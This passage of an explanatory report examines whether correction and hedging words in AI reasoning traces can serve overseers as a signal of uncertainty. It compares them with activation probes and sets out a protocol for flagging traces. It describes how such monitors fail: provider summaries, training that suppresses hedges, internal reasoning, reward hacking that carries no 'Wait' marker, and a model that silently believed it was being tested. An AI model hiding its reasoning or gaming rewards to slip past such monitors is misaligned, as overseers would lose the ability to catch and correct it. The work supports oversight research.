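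The most useful result is that 96.1 percent of answers were correct in traces with no hedging words, compared with roughly 80 percent overall. These traces made up a quarter of the total. Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 errors in this group and judged that only eight were real, which would raise the figure to 99.4 percent. They didn't re-examine the 1,330 answers marked correct, so their audit could only raise the figure. Counting hedging words could not have flagged the eight real errors, which had an average stated confidence of 98 percent.

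Hedging in the final answer is a much poorer guide. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They turned the models' reasoning off or set it to its lowest level.

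When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. More than half of the answers they did give were wrong, but they rarely presented them as guesses. Across both forms, 75.3 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for unhedged ones, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. A reader who sees only the answer therefore has less evidence about whether it is right than one who can search the trace.

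### When the words change or disappear

A count of correction words that works for one model can mislead for another, because training determines how a model uses these words. In Boppana and colleagues' data, even the consistently confident traces of GPT-OSS-120B averaged between two and three inflections in fifty steps. An overseer using R1's numbers would estimate a 68 to 83 percent chance that such a trace was less confident.

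Length and checking can also mean different things in different models. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) paired one model's failed attempts at logic problems with another model's successful attempts at the same problems. When Llama 3 8B failed and Qwen3-14B succeeded, the failed traces were about half as long and contained more checking. Those differences disappeared when both models came from the same family, but failed traces were more repetitive in both comparisons.

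Pandey and colleagues dealt with much of this by building a separate word list for every model from 90 traces, without needing to know which answers were correct. With these lists, the absence of hedging words was informative for six of the seven models, and at least 90 percent of each one's answers without hedging were correct. The signal was still available more often for some models than for others. Only 4.3 percent of Qwen3 4B's traces had no hedging words, compared with 30.2 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

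The word list needs checking. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) used a fixed list that includes "instead of", "rather than" and "option B" alongside "wait" and "scratch that". A model can write "option B" without reconsidering anything. The paper uses the counts only to compare experimental conditions, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked them against human labels. An overseer could read a few hundred matches and drop the phrases that rarely introduce a reconsideration.

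Getting complete traces is a harder problem. In 2025, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly because its complete traces were available. By April 2026, the commercial services were giving Pandey and colleagues only compressed summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary may leave out a "Wait" or replace it with a neutral description, so a count of correction words partly measures how the provider writes summaries.

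The effect differed greatly between providers. No hedging words appeared in 53.3 percent of Claude's summaries, and 98.1 percent of those had correct answers. Only seven of Gemini's summaries (0.9 percent) had no hedging words, and four of those had correct answers. Outsiders can still calibrate a count on summaries, but they have to recalibrate it whenever the provider changes how it produces them. The provider can avoid this problem by running the count itself on the raw traces or by giving independent evaluators access to them.

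Developers also have good reasons to train models to write less. The Decoder's article *study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes a method that trained a small R1 model to stop sooner. On one coordinate problem, the original model used 1,381 tokens and cross-checked its answer several times, while the retrained one reached the same answer in 712. On AIME 2025, the method halved Qwen3-8B's average response length, from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens, without reducing accuracy.

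The article doesn't report how often the retrained models wrote "wait", but fewer cross-checks presumably mean fewer markers. If the training mostly removes routine checks of settled answers, the remaining markers could be more informative. But the training could equally teach the model to omit expressions of doubt whether or not it is uncertain. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing hedges could distort their score, but haven't tested by how much. An overseer would have to measure the rates again after each round of training.

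Rewarding a model based on how often it writes correction words can change the count without changing the uncertainty the count used to track. Developers who want to monitor these words should therefore keep them out of the reward.

### Compared with reading activations

Running a probe also takes little computation, because the model has already computed the activations that the probe uses. Most of the work comes earlier, in getting access to the activations, collecting labelled examples and training the probe. Once trained, the probe can estimate the quantity of interest directly. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on GPQA-Diamond as soon as their probe reached 80 percent confidence. This halved the number of tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. The burst rule has no comparable result, though the models and tasks were different.

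Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review also found that methods using a model's internal state tend to estimate its confidence better than asking the model how confident it is. But probes of that internal state can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar material, so they need calibration as much as counts of correction words do.

Text methods don't have to rely on a hand-picked list of words. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues set nine tasks in analysing reasoning traces, such as predicting what a model will do next. When they tested monitors on material unlike the examples used to develop them, probes often did better than a language model instructed to read the trace, and so did a simple classifier based on how distinctive each word is. A classifier like this could learn that "perhaps" matters for one model and "wait" for another. It would still need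 labels from a probe or from forced answers to track belief.

Companies are beginning to present activation monitors as practical tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes to detect this signal and describes them as efficient enough for real-time use on a large scale. Monitoring for correction words could miss such cheating, because a model that cheats competently may have no reason to write "Wait".

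A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. One module turns an activation into a plain-language description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

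This method takes far more compute than searching for a word, because both modules start as copies of the model under study and need reinforcement learning. The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Lindsey (2026) gives Anthropic's view of the choice in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which the company published on December 3. Lindsey writes that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models grow more capable, and that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

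Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, they will also change more of their answers without writing any correction words that a monitor could count. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

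### A prompt for closer inspection

Correction words are most defensible as a monitoring signal where a false alarm does little harm and a missed case does no more harm than having no monitor. *TrigReason* (2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. In its system, a small reasoning model works alongside a large one, and hesitation words help to detect when the small model is stuck. A false alarm mainly wastes some computation. The researchers derived the list of words from 960 traces by two small models. They had a larger model pick out hesitant steps, looked for phrases that were common in those steps, and kept only those that consistently expressed hesitation in context.

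An overseer could use the words in a similar way to decide which traces to examine with better tools. For each model and type of task, the overseer would first estimate the model's belief at each step of a few hundred traces, using a probe, forced answers or preferably both. The overseer would then compare the rates of correction markers in settled and unsettled traces, counting a burst as one event. The comparison should include trace length, which is easy to measure, because there is no reason to count the markers if they don't help identify unsettled traces better than length alone.

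The overseer can set the threshold according to how many traces they have time to inspect. They should follow up a flag with a probe reading, a fresh attempt at the question or a careful look at the steps around the marker, rather than log it as a change of mind.

Some of the inspected traces should be a random sample of those without a flag. Only this sample protects against confident mistakes and changes of answer that come without a correction phrase. It also matters for unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, which AISI's primer says monitoring should catch, because a model can pursue either without hesitating. If the probes find belief shifts about as often in the random sample as in the flagged traces, the overseer should stop using the words to look for revision in that model.
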